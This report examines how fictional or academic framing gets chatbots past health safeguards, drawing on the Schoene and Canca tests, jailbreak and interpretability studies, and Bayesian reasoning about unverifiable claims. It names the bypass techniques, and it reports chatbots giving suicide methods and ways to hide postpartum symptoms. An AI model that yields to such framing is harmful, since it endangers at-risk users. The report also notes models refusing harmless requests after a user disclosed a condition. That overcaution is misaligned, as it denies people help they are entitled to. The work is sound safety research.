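# Fictional framing as a way past chatbot safeguards on health topics

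## What fictional framing is and what health information it is used to obtain

Fictional framing means presenting a request to a chatbot as material for a story, so that the risky act belongs to a character and not to the user. In a typical case, a novelist asks about postpartum depression because a character in her book has it and wants to hide it. A mother who is ill could send the same message, and the chatbot cannot check who wrote it. A reply that makes the scene convincing may also contain advice that would help a real patient hide the illness from her doctor.

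In a 2026 study, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University in the United States posed as such a novelist, and the DeepSeek chatbot gave them ways to hide the symptoms from family or a doctor, according to Northeastern's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large amount of writing, which does not by itself teach it to treat harmful passages differently from others. Developers then train it further on examples of how they want it to respond. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this process for mental health. The company writes guides that define sensitive conversations and describe good and bad replies. Clinicians write ideal answers and rate the model's own, and training makes the model more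 likely to give replies that fit the guides. The result is a tendency rather than a fixed rule, and it can vary with the wording of a request. On more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading scored the updated GPT-5 as compliant 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The post covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but does not mention postpartum depression.

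Many products also run a filter, a separate model that sorts the user's messages or the chatbot's replies into categories, some of which the product blocks or handles differently. The classifier in *Opir* (2026) groups suicide risk, self-injury and eating disorders under self-harm and splits each into six narrower labels, including one for concealing self-injury. Filters have trouble with rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Out of a million messages, a filter that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 495 correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

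Then there are rules for the product around the model. In September 2025 OpenAI was starting to move some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company was also strengthening protections for teenagers and letting users add trusted contacts, and it has since widened access to crisis hotlines. Some of these measures only start once the system has detected distress, and a cheerful message about chapter nine of a novel may show none. (Developers also have rules on how a model should treat fiction itself.)

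### Jailbreaks, direct prompts and subtle prompts

A safeguard is any trained behaviour, filter or product rule meant to prevent harmful replies. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to withhold. TIME defines it similarly. A jailbreak can consist of ordinary sentences and doesn't necessarily require technical skill.

Researchers who test safeguards write messages on behalf of an imaginary user. In a direct prompt, the user states an intent to do something harmful. In a subtle prompt, the user hides that intent behind another purpose, such as writing a novel. The user is imaginary in both cases, so "fictional" in "fictional framing" refers only to the story that the user claims to be asking about.

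Some other tests use "directness" to mean something different. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on safety testing for mental health, uses three levels of directness to vary how plainly a user talks about a problem. Its least direct example on substance use opens with a remark about an after-work routine. Being vague about a problem in this way is different from giving a false reason for asking.

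Academic framing presents the same request as research, study or hypothetical argument, so the user can ask in her own name without inventing a character. In Schoene and Canca's earlier work, described by Northeastern University (2025), four models refused to give advice on self-harm and suicide until Schoene said that the question was hypothetical or for research.

Asking the chatbot to play a character is a separate technique. People instruct chatbots to act as therapists, for example, and share the instructions on TikTok, Instagram and Reddit, according to Brown University's *New study* (2025). These instructions change the chatbot's role, whereas the novelist still treats it as an assistant helping with a book and changes only her stated reason for asking. A user can do both at once by asking the chatbot to speak as the depressed mother.

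Here, "sensitive health information" means information that could help someone harm themselves, worsen an illness or hide it from the people caring for them. The risk comes from what the chatbot outputs, whatever the user has typed in. In most writing about health, the phrase means patient records, which raise a separate privacy problem. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 13% of American adults had put personal medical information such as test results into an AI tool, and that 77% worried about the privacy of what people enter.

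### Postpartum depression and how clinicians find it

Most women have a few days of tearfulness, anxiety and mood swings after a birth, commonly called the baby blues. These usually peak between the third and fifth day and pass within two weeks without treatment. Postpartum depression is a clinical condition that lasts longer and needs assessment. In UNN's *Am I a bad mother?*, the Kyiv perinatal psychologist Tetiana Pershyna lists its signs:

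- persistent low mood or a feeling of emptiness
- loss of interest in things that used to matter
- marked anxiety, guilt, worthlessness or hopelessness
- difficulty with everyday tasks and with caring for oneself or the child
- disturbed sleep and appetite that the baby's schedule does not explain

It can begin during pregnancy or in the weeks and months after the birth. The treatment is psychotherapy and, if needed, medication. A mother can have it without crying constantly, and she may not realise she is ill.

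Pershyna puts the frequency at about one woman in seven or eight. National Geographic's *Why Postpartum Mental Illness Doesn’t Always Look Like Depression* (2026) gives about one in eight for the United States, counting women with a recent live birth who report symptoms. The figure depends a good deal on the question asked. Thompson (2026) reports in *UMD Study* that when a survey of more than 13,000 women in 16 US states asked directly about need, 28.8% said they had needed mental health care after giving birth. Studies that rely on screening or diagnosis find postpartum mood and anxiety disorders in 10–20%. The higher survey figure suggests that a fair number of women who want help never appear in the clinical figures. It doesn't show that screening misses half the cases, because it includes women who may not meet the criteria for any disorder.

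Clinicians have no blood test for the condition, so they commonly use the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a short questionnaire on which the woman rates her recent feelings. A high score leads to further assessment. Without such a questionnaire, staff can miss nearly all cases. In *Quality of perinatal depression care in primary care setting in Nigeria*, 218 of 2,989 pregnant women scored 10 or more on the scale, the study's threshold. The clinics' own staff had identified three of those women at the first visit.

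The questionnaire depends on honest answers, but one in five women in a large national study by Forder and colleagues said they had not always answered screening questions honestly, and almost 40% had felt some discomfort at being asked. *Opening the door*, a study of midwives that discusses this result, adds that honesty was less likely among women with a history of mental illness, money troubles, little support or an abusive partner. A screening programme would particularly want to reach these women. *Pregnant Women’s Views on the Feasibility and Acceptability of Web-Based Mental Health* reports that only 79% of the 460 pregnant women in a separate survey thought they could be completely honest if their clinician asked about their mental health.

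Women hold back partly out of shame. *‘Next Stop: Mum’*, an evaluation of a Polish prevention programme, cites self-stigma, fear of seeming a bad mother and lack of trust in the clinician as reasons. Women in the programme who filled in the Edinburgh scale alone online had higher average scores than those who did so with a midwife present. The evaluation attributes this to anonymity, which is plausible, but women who already felt unwell may also have been more likely to look for an online test. In the survey of 460 women, expected honesty did not depend on whether the questions came on paper or on a screen. If privacy does help, the absence of another person in the room may matter more than the device.

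A woman who hides her symptoms can therefore get a normal score, which gives nobody a reason to refer her. The Australian GP Karmakar (2026), in *As a GP, I see new mums every week*, describes a patient at her second baby's six-week check who was organised and pleasant and had a normal score. Karmakar nearly let her go, then asked one more question, and the woman cried for the rest of the appointment. If she had gone home, her treatment would have been delayed until someone else noticed. Early detection and management can reduce both the symptoms and their severity, according to *A qualitative inquiry on pregnant women’s preferences for mental health screening*. In the United States, mental health conditions are the leading cause of pregnancy-related death. Concealment is not the only obstacle to care. A third of the American women who said they needed care went without it, and the biggest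 practical barrier was lack of time.

### What a novelist might ask

Some of the questions a novelist might ask are plainly useful, such as what the symptoms are, how doctors treat them, how the illness differs from ordinary exhaustion and what it feels like to have it. Health services publish this information because they want mothers and their families to have it. Withholding it would protect no one, and if the novelist were really a woman with the illness, these answers would be the most likely to send her to a doctor.

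Questions about concealment are contested. The novelist wants her character to hide the illness, and asks why a woman would do so and what it does to her marriage. Published research already discusses the reasons. *Disclosure of symptoms of postnatal depression* (Chew-Graham, Sharp and colleagues, 2009) draws on interviews with women, GPs and health visitors about this subject, and *The paradox of screening* found that some rural mothers saw the questionnaire as a hurdle to get over. A truthful answer could help a reader to recognise herself or her sister, but it could also make hiding seem normal to someone who is already doing it. The larger difficulty is that explaining why a woman hides the illness can lead to explaining how. A scene in which the character misleads her health visitor needs some dialogue, which can be vague or exact.

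The risky questions ask for advice on deceiving a clinician that a real patient could use at an appointment. The story makes no difference to whether the advice works. One way to judge a reply is to remove the character's name and see whether what remains would serve as instructions. Most novels don't need such instructions, since the plot requires only that the doctor in the book believes the character. A writer who cares about realism might disagree, and no sharp line separates convincing detail from usable advice. But the difference between explaining a woman's fear and coaching her answers is usually clear enough, and it depends more on the reply's content than on its topic.

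### How many people take mental health questions to chatbots

In a KFF poll of American adults in late February and early March 2026, 16% said they had used an AI tool for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. Only 42% of these users said they later followed up with a mental health professional.

Other surveys give higher numbers, partly because they cover narrower groups. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so within the past month. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) puts the figure at nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI, and almost half of users in severe psychological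 distress. In Singapore the share is one person in five, according to AsiaOne's own survey, reported in *Would you talk to an AI chatbot about your mental health?* (2026).

Young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice has grown quickly. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had sought such advice from a chatbot, which would be about 8.2 million people nationally (*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 2026). A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those who had sought advice from a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it. Adults value the privacy too, and 18% of all American adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses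 to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

People in immediate danger are a small share of users but still a large number. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has since passed 900 million weekly users, according to the company's count cited in Mills Rodrigo (2026), *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. If the share has held, about 1.35 million people have such conversations each week. The estimate covers only explicit signs, so it would probably leave out anyone who attributed their plans to a character.

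## Why a stated purpose changes a chatbot's answer

A chatbot usually has only the text of the conversation, whereas a librarian can see who is asking and a doctor can look up the patient's notes. When a message asks how a depressed mother might hide her illness, the model has to infer from the wording who is likely to be asking and what a reader could do with the answer. The claim to be writing a novel is evidence only about who is asking. Some products also give the model notes from earlier conversations, but these rarely prove that somebody is writing a book.

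A stated purpose might reasonably change a chatbot's answer, because most people who mention a novel are probably harmless. But mentioning a novel might also weaken refusals no matter who is asking, which would be a bad reason for the answer to change. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases the user gives a reason and the chatbot answers.

### Competing aims and failed generalisation

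*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why safeguards fail, proposes two explanations, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. Refusing a novelist would be unhelpful, but coaching a patient to deceive her doctor would be unsafe, and training doesn't determine in advance which aim takes priority in a given conversation.

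Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a large and varied body of text, but refusal training uses a smaller, narrower set of examples. If a request comes in a form that refusal training did not cover, the model may be able to answer it without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas by building jailbreaks from them and trying these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' safety testing and 317 more that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The jailbreaks worked on all 32 and on more than 96% of the prompts overall. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one jailbreak, it produced no forbidden answers, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

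Those models are more than three years old and the success rates are out of date, but the two explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses both, and treats a statement that a request is for education or research as a case of competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling them a "prominent hypothesis" and saying that researchers still don't sufficiently understand why particular jailbreaks succeed.

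Fictional framing could work either because refusal training doesn't cover it or because the aims of training conflict. Training text is full of novels, so a request for help with a scene resembles that text more than a coded message would. But if the refusal examples mostly show people asking for themselves, they may not cover a question about a character. The fix depends on the cause. If the problem is coverage, developers can add fictional requests to refusal training and expect the gap to shrink. If the aims conflict, more training only shifts the balance between them, and some real novelists lose answers they should have had. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the training objectives themselves.

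### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers have also looked inside open models to see where refusals break down. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single internal signal largely controls whether such a model refuses, and researchers have since investigated whether models represent harmfulness separately from that signal. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones to get a "direction" that represents harmfulness. They can then add this direction to the model's numbers partway through a computation and see how the reply changes.

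In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, of two Llama models and one Qwen model. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted grouped with other harmful requests at the first point and with accepted requests at the second.

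To check that the two directions have different effects, the researchers gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though a refusing model would also say "No".

Some jailbreaks in the study weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Persuasion, in which the user rewords a request to give the model reasons to comply, sometimes lowered the harm signal too. A novelist's explanation is more like persuasion than like a string of machine-generated characters, so it may sometimes change how the model represents the request as well as whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harm signal. Depending on the model, it caught between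 41.6% and 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got through, while the separate filter Llama Guard 3 caught at most 17.8%.

Later work also found that the two signals are separate, but the results differ on how strongly one drives the other. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that strengthening the recognition of harm did not by itself produce more refusals. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding their harmfulness direction made one Llama model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models. The results may differ because of the choice of model or the method used to extract the direction.

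*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) is the closest work to fictional framing. It placed harmful requests from two standard test sets inside academic, military, security-testing and historical settings, each with a role, a scenario and instructions for the reply. Four open models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set, and between 0 and 10.4% of the requests inside the role-play.

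The researchers also wrote a harmless version of each request and measured how far apart the model's numbers for the two were. A score of 1 means the difference was as large as it was without role-play. On one test set, in the three models that allowed the comparison, requests that the models no longer refused still scored 0.75–0.80 at the request itself. Just before the reply began, they scored only 0.09–0.14, compared with 0.26–0.30 for requests that the models still refused. Editing the numbers at that later point could restore refusals, which is evidence that they influence the reply and don't merely accompany it. However, the edits were imprecise, and one kind raised refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points in Google's Gemma.

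We can't assume a drop of this size for novelists, because none of the settings involved a novel or a health question, and for three of the four models the plain requests came with a standard system message that the role-play versions lacked. The effects of the role-play's parts also depended on each other. Adding a scenario to the reply instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 points on average, adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the role to both raised it by 12.4. A writer who says what her book is about supplies a scenario but perhaps no special instructions, so I expect her message to have a smaller effect, if any.

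A month later, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what information a model's refusals depend on. In the model OLMo-3, he swapped parts of the internal numbers between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. As he included more moral features in the swap, the effect on the model's moral judgements grew from 5% to 66% of what a full swap produced. The effect on refusal never passed 27%, about what a single harm cue could account for. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusal depended on about as broad a range of moral content as judgement did. The samples are small, the statistical test of the gap in OLMo-3 was inconclusive, and OLMo-3 seldom refuses.

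He also tested GPT-OSS, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Inserting incriminating arguments into that reasoning made it refuse all 7 harmless requests, and inserting excuses made it answer 6 of 10 harmful ones. Ordinary users can't normally edit a chatbot's reasoning, but a model might copy a user's stated purpose into its reasoning as a premise, with a similar result. The study did not test this.

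A chatbot that answers a risky question may still carry an internal signal that the question is harmful. Researchers don't yet know whether a user's claim to be writing a novel typically lowers that signal or only weakens its link to refusal. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers, and the large commercial chatbots may work differently.

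### What an unverifiable claim is worth

Even a model without this weakness would have to estimate how likely the novelist is to be telling the truth. Bayes' rule gives that probability when the relevant percentages are known. The percentages here are illustrative.

Suppose 5% of the people who ask a certain question are at risk. Of the other 95%, 60% say they are novelists. Of those at risk, only 30% do. The chance that someone who makes the claim is at risk is then:

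(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.015 ÷ 0.585 ≈ 2.6%

Out of 1,000 askers, 585 claim to be novelists, and 15 of those 585 are at risk. That is roughly half the rate among all askers, so it is sensible for a model to give people who make the claim a somewhat fuller answer.

Now suppose word gets round that the framing works, and 90% of those at risk start using it while everyone else behaves as before:

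(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7.3%

Making the claim now marks an asker as riskier than average. People who don't make it become the safer group, with their risk falling from 8.4% to 1.3%. A chatbot that still answered less cautiously in response to the claim would be most cautious with the safer group. The turning point comes when risky and safe askers make the claim equally often, because the claim then gives no information about risk, which stays at 5%.

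An unverifiable claim becomes weaker evidence once a chatbot is more willing to answer people who make it. Anyone can type that she is writing a novel, and those who most want the answer have the most reason to say so. A login available only to clinicians would remain more reliable evidence because it is harder to fake.

A risk of 7.3% doesn't settle whether to answer, since 570 of the 615 people making the claim are not at risk. At first, a full answer does more good than harm if the harm to one person at risk is less than 38 times the benefit to one person who isn't. After the change, the limit is about 13 times. Questions about symptoms fall well under both limits, and coaching on how to deceive a clinician probably exceeds both, so the claim matters most for questions in between. For those, a model can also answer but leave out the harmful detail. These calculations assume that the user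 has said nothing else. If she has already declared an intent to harm herself, the starting risk is far above 5%, and a later claim of an academic purpose should barely change it.

### Experiments that vary the asker or the context

Three recent studies varied who appeared to be asking or the wording around a request, and measured the effect on chatbots' answers. None tested users who claimed to be writing fiction.

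The largest study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases. Each case had three versions, written as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative and a person describing herself. Each version came with five questions, and every model answered each question three times, for a total of 35,055 replies. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of replies to the clinician version and 95% of replies to the other two. All 41 models gave this advice less often in the clinician version.

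Models also gave clinicians more information than patients. Among replies that mentioned one drug used in binge-eating disorder, 70 of 240 to clinicians included a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers. When asked simply what to do, models recommended the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked directly about medication, models recommended it in 79% of replies. Patients who knew to ask could therefore get much of the information that the models otherwise left out.

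In the audit's sample case, on depression, the clinician never states her profession. The only evidence of it is her clinical shorthand and her reference to "this patient". This is the audit's closest parallel to the novelist, because an unverified identity went with a more detailed answer. However, the clinician version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the caregiver version named it in six and the patient version in seven, so some of the difference in the answers may come from the diagnosis rather than the asker. Flathers and colleagues consider tailoring answers to whoever seems to be asking, but warn that inferring this from text is "adversarially brittle", which is the problem in the Bayes example.

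Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested whether telling a model about a user's mental health condition changes its behavior. The models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They received each of 176 tasks in three versions: with no information about the user, with a bland paragraph about her job and hobbies, and with the same paragraph plus a sentence saying she had a mental health condition. Refusals of harmful tasks mostly rose with each addition. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of them with no user information, 56.8% with the bland paragraph, and 61.9% when the condition was mentioned.

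Several models also refused more harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when it had no information about the user and 46.0% when the user had disclosed a condition. Much of the change came from the bland paragraph, and disclosing the condition had a modest further effect that was not always statistically significant. The effect was also easy to override. With a simple jailbreak, DeepSeek refused none of the harmful tasks, whatever it had been told about the user. Yildirim leaves open whether the models were applying extra caution or reproducing stigma. Either way, a person who is open about her illness may get less help with harmless requests, which gives her a reason to pose as somebody else. These were agent tasks, however, not health questions.

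The third study found less evidence that who is asking affects the answer. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) built 2,075 mental health questions from four elements: the user's background, the topic, the situation and the emotional tone. They put the questions to one model, Llama 3.3, and people checked the replies. The model gave false or invented clinical information in 6.5% of replies and left out something clinically important in 13.2%. For questions about crisis and suicide, the omission rate reached 36.2%.

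Ni and colleagues then matched bad replies with good ones whose questions were similar in three of the four elements, and compared the fourth. User background, topic and tone made no detectable difference, although the paper's summary names tone as a risk factor. Questions that led to omissions described the situation in 21.6 words on average, against 12.9 for the matched questions, and in harder language. A novelist setting up a scene may well write at length, so she could get a reply that lacks safety advice even if her profession has no effect on the model's answer.

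This is compatible with the audit, because Ni and colleagues counted errors and gaps, while Flathers and colleagues measured how much detail and caution each asker received. A reply can vary in detail and caution without being wrong. The test of user background was also weak. Caregivers, for example, appeared in only 2.7% of the questions (about 56), so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in how the model treated them.

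## Changing the stated purpose after declaring an intent to self-harm

A user who asks how to hurt herself and then says she is asking for academic reasons has given the chatbot much more to go on than an unsupported claim about a novel. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested whether chatbots take the first request into account. They released the paper in July 2025 as a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

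The project started with a chance finding, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025). Schoene asked ChatGPT directly about ending her life, and it gave her a crisis line. In the same session, she presented the request as hypothetical and academic, and within minutes ChatGPT gave her detailed instructions. She then brought in Canca, an ethicist, and they tried similar conversations on other chatbots.

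### The tests and their results

Schoene and Canca wrote two scripts by hand, one of nine messages about self-harm and one of eleven about suicide. Each opens with a first-person question that implies the imaginary user's intent clearly enough that few people would miss it, but doesn't state it. Later messages present the same inquiry as academic or hypothetical, but she never retracts the intent or claims that she was doing research all along.

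They ran the scripts on the paid and free versions of ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity AI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi, a conversational chatbot. These versions are now old, and Northeastern University calls Gemini 2.0 Flash and the older ChatGPT "largely defunct". Four of the six systems failed on self-harm and two failed on suicide:

| System | Self-harm | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
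| ChatGPT-4o (paid) | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT-4o (free) | Held | Held |
| Perplexity AI | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi | Held | Held |

The two failures on suicide were the most serious. The paid version of ChatGPT and Perplexity both described methods and tailored the information to the user, though ChatGPT refused once before resuming. A practising doctor reviewed the systems' claims and calculations and confirmed that the information could lead to lethal harm. These replies would fail under any reasonable scoring rule, so the finding that some commercial chatbots gave dangerous help after a user declared an intent to self-harm doesn't depend on strict scoring.

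The other results were milder. Gemini gave overviews of self-harm but refused to produce a detailed list. When asked about suicide, it shifted to how ethics, history and social science study the subject. Claude gave general academic information and help contacts. The free version of ChatGPT and Pi refused both requests and offered help contacts.

### Problems with the counts

Schoene and Canca write in their introduction that five of the six systems failed at least one test, but their table shows only four. They also say there that the failures happened in fewer than two turns of conversation, but the earliest one described in the results came at the second message, and most came later. They call Pi the only system that gave no information, although they report that free ChatGPT gave none either.

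The result for Claude is harder to explain. The table lists it as failing the self-harm test and passing the suicide test, yet the text describes its replies to both as high-level academic information without explicit methods, tools or examples. If such replies count as failures, Claude should have failed both tests, and the number of chatbots that failed the suicide test would rise to at least three. If they don't, Claude passed both, and the number that failed the self-harm test falls to three, or to two if Gemini's refusal to give the detailed list is enough for a pass.

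Another discrepancy is The Star's report that Gemini returned an overview of ways people have ended their lives, which is difficult to reconcile with a passing result on suicide. The reporter may have been describing a different conversation.

Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they had no rigorous framework or quantitative threshold for deciding when a system had failed, which probably explains some of these inconsistencies. Scoring is a problem across the field. They also changed the wording slightly for some systems and stopped early with others that kept refusing. They don't report how many times they ran each script, so they have little support for calling the bypass reliable. The table has only one entry per system and test, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate in the usual sense.

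It is hard to tell from these results whether the paid version of ChatGPT-4o is less safe than the free one. The free account had a usage limit, and when the researchers reached it they continued with the standard ChatGPT model, so part of the free test may have involved a different model. The difference could also be due to chance. If a chatbot fails half the time, two identical copies tested once each will get different results half the time.

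The study also had no comparison conversations. The researchers would have needed to run the same scripts without the academic framing to isolate its effect, and without the opening statement of intent to find out whether it made the systems more careful. The failures could therefore come partly from persistence, since a user who keeps asking may eventually get an answer whatever reason she gives. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Perplexity began giving surface-level information about self-harm before the script had mentioned any academic purpose.

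The researchers had also refined the scripts by trying different wordings and orders on several models. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it makes the result a poor guide to how often an ordinary distressed user would get past the safeguards. In Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* (2025), Schoene said that effectively every safeguard failed, but the preprint's results are more mixed.

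### The argument for a persistent safeguard

Schoene and Canca consider two reasons why a model might answer after such an opening. It may have lost track of the first message, which they think unlikely because the models otherwise seemed to retain the conversation, or it may give the academic purpose more weight than the earlier intent. They could not tell which because they had no access to the models' internal workings, but they consider either one inadequate.

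They argue that a declared intent to cause serious and imminent harm should trigger a safeguard that is much harder to undo. Giving a new reason for the same request would not be enough to switch it off. They would apply this to suicide and self-harm, intimate partner violence, mass shootings and explosives.

A simple calculation supports continued caution when a user declares an intent to self-harm and then claims an academic purpose that can't be verified. Suppose that 90% of people who open with such a declaration are at risk, and that those who aren't are twice as likely to go on to mention an academic purpose. The claim would then lower the probability that the user is at risk only to about 82%. These figures are illustrative, but the claim would have to be far more common among safe users than among those at risk to justify a return to normal answers.

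They also argue that suicidal episodes are often short, and that keeping someone away from the means of self-harm during one can save her life. Canca accepts that some people have legitimate reasons to want detailed information, and in The Star she suggests a waiting period like the ones some American states impose on gun purchases. A delay seems easier to defend than a permanent block, because a researcher loses little by waiting a day or two and a person in crisis may be past the worst by then.

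Schoene and Canca acknowledge that the information is available elsewhere, but point out that research databases don't present it in such a digestible form or tailor it to one person. Canca also told Northeastern University that making the instructions more convenient, as one system tried to do, served no purpose even for research. If a chatbot delayed its answer, people could still turn to other sources, so the benefit would depend on how many stopped looking, which the study didn't measure.

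The proposal also leaves much of the design open. Developers would need a standard for which messages trigger the safeguard, and Schoene and Canca say that no such standard is in general use. Developers would also need a way to lift the safeguard. They could not simply lift it when the user says she didn't mean it, because that is as easy to type as a claim of academic purpose.

How long the restriction should last is also unresolved. If it ends with the conversation, the user can avoid it by starting a new one. If the product carries it over through its memory of past chats, a misread joke or a quoted lyric could restrict someone's answers for weeks. Joel Stoddard, a psychiatrist at the University of Colorado who studies suicide prevention, argues in the same news report that society, not companies alone, should decide what balance of risk and benefit is acceptable.

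Schoene and Canca themselves raise the main objection to a persistent safeguard, which is that users have an easy "cheat-code". They can hide their intent and give another purpose from the start. Schoene and Canca expect that policy discussion, creative discourse or harm prevention would work as well as academic research. Creative discourse would include the novelist, but they didn't test it, so their 2025 study contains only a prediction about fictional framing.

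Someone who plans ahead would get around the safeguard, but it would still protect someone who states her intent and thinks of an excuse only after the chatbot refuses. It seems plausible that an impulsive person would do this, and the scripts roughly follow the same sequence.

The safeguard may also have a side effect that the preprint doesn't discuss. If people learn that disclosing an intent to self-harm in their first message restricts everything afterwards, they have a reason to hide it, much as some mothers have reasons not to answer a screening questionnaire honestly. The chatbot would then miss the clearest sign that it should offer help. Developers could reduce this risk by designing the chatbot to withhold information about methods but keep talking with the user and help her reach someone.

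The objection leads Schoene and Canca to think it may be impossible, with current technology, for one general-purpose chatbot to be safe for vulnerable people, resistant to malicious users and useful to everyone. One remedy they mention is to restrict some functions to users with verified credentials.

### The same scripts in 2026

It is unclear what the companies did about the findings. The Star reports that they changed their models, which now shut down talk of self-harm when given the researchers' prompts. Northeastern University reported at about the same time that the researchers had received only automated acknowledgements from the companies. Both accounts could be true if the companies made changes without telling the researchers.

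In January 2026, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reused the two scripts as one of four tests of Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support. They compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and ran each script 100 times on each model. A judge model, GPT-4o, decided after every turn whether the reply contained enough information to answer the user's original question. Nearly every turn passed:

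| Model | Unsafe turns, self-harm (of 900) | Unsafe turns, suicide (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 12 |

The percentages are based on turns and would look worse if the researchers had counted conversations. GPT-5.2's 12 unsafe turns are 1.1% of its turns on the suicide script, but they could have come from 2 to 12 of its 100 conversations. For a user in danger, one unsafe reply may be enough to cause harm.

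A fixed script also makes it easier for a model to accumulate safe turns. Several of the later messages only make sense if the model has answered an earlier one, so a model that refuses early may pass the rest without being tested much. Schoene and Canca could adjust their wording to the conversation, and did so for some systems.

Stamatis and colleagues report no significant difference between Ash and any of the other models, with a p-value of 1 for every comparison. That can't be right for GPT-5.2 on suicide. Applying the same test to 12 unsafe turns against 1 gives a p-value of about 0.003, although the evidence is weaker than that because turns from the same conversation are not independent. They also write that DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 scored near 100%, but their results table for these scripts doesn't include them.

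The result for GPT-4o is surprising because the paid version of ChatGPT-4o had failed both tests in 2025. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between. But the 2026 study also used OpenAI's programming interface instead of ChatGPT, and a stricter definition of an unsafe reply than the one under which Claude apparently failed in 2025. GPT-4o also judged its own replies. Still, the improvement is consistent with the Northeastern follow-up, in which most newer chatbots kept to their safeguards on suicide and self-harm.

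Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth had research funding from it. These ties matter less for the reused scripts, where Ash did no better than GPT-5, than for the other tests, where it usually did better. Ash was also cautious on questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as requests for national suicide statistics. It answered these directly 5.25% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could be indiscriminate avoidance.

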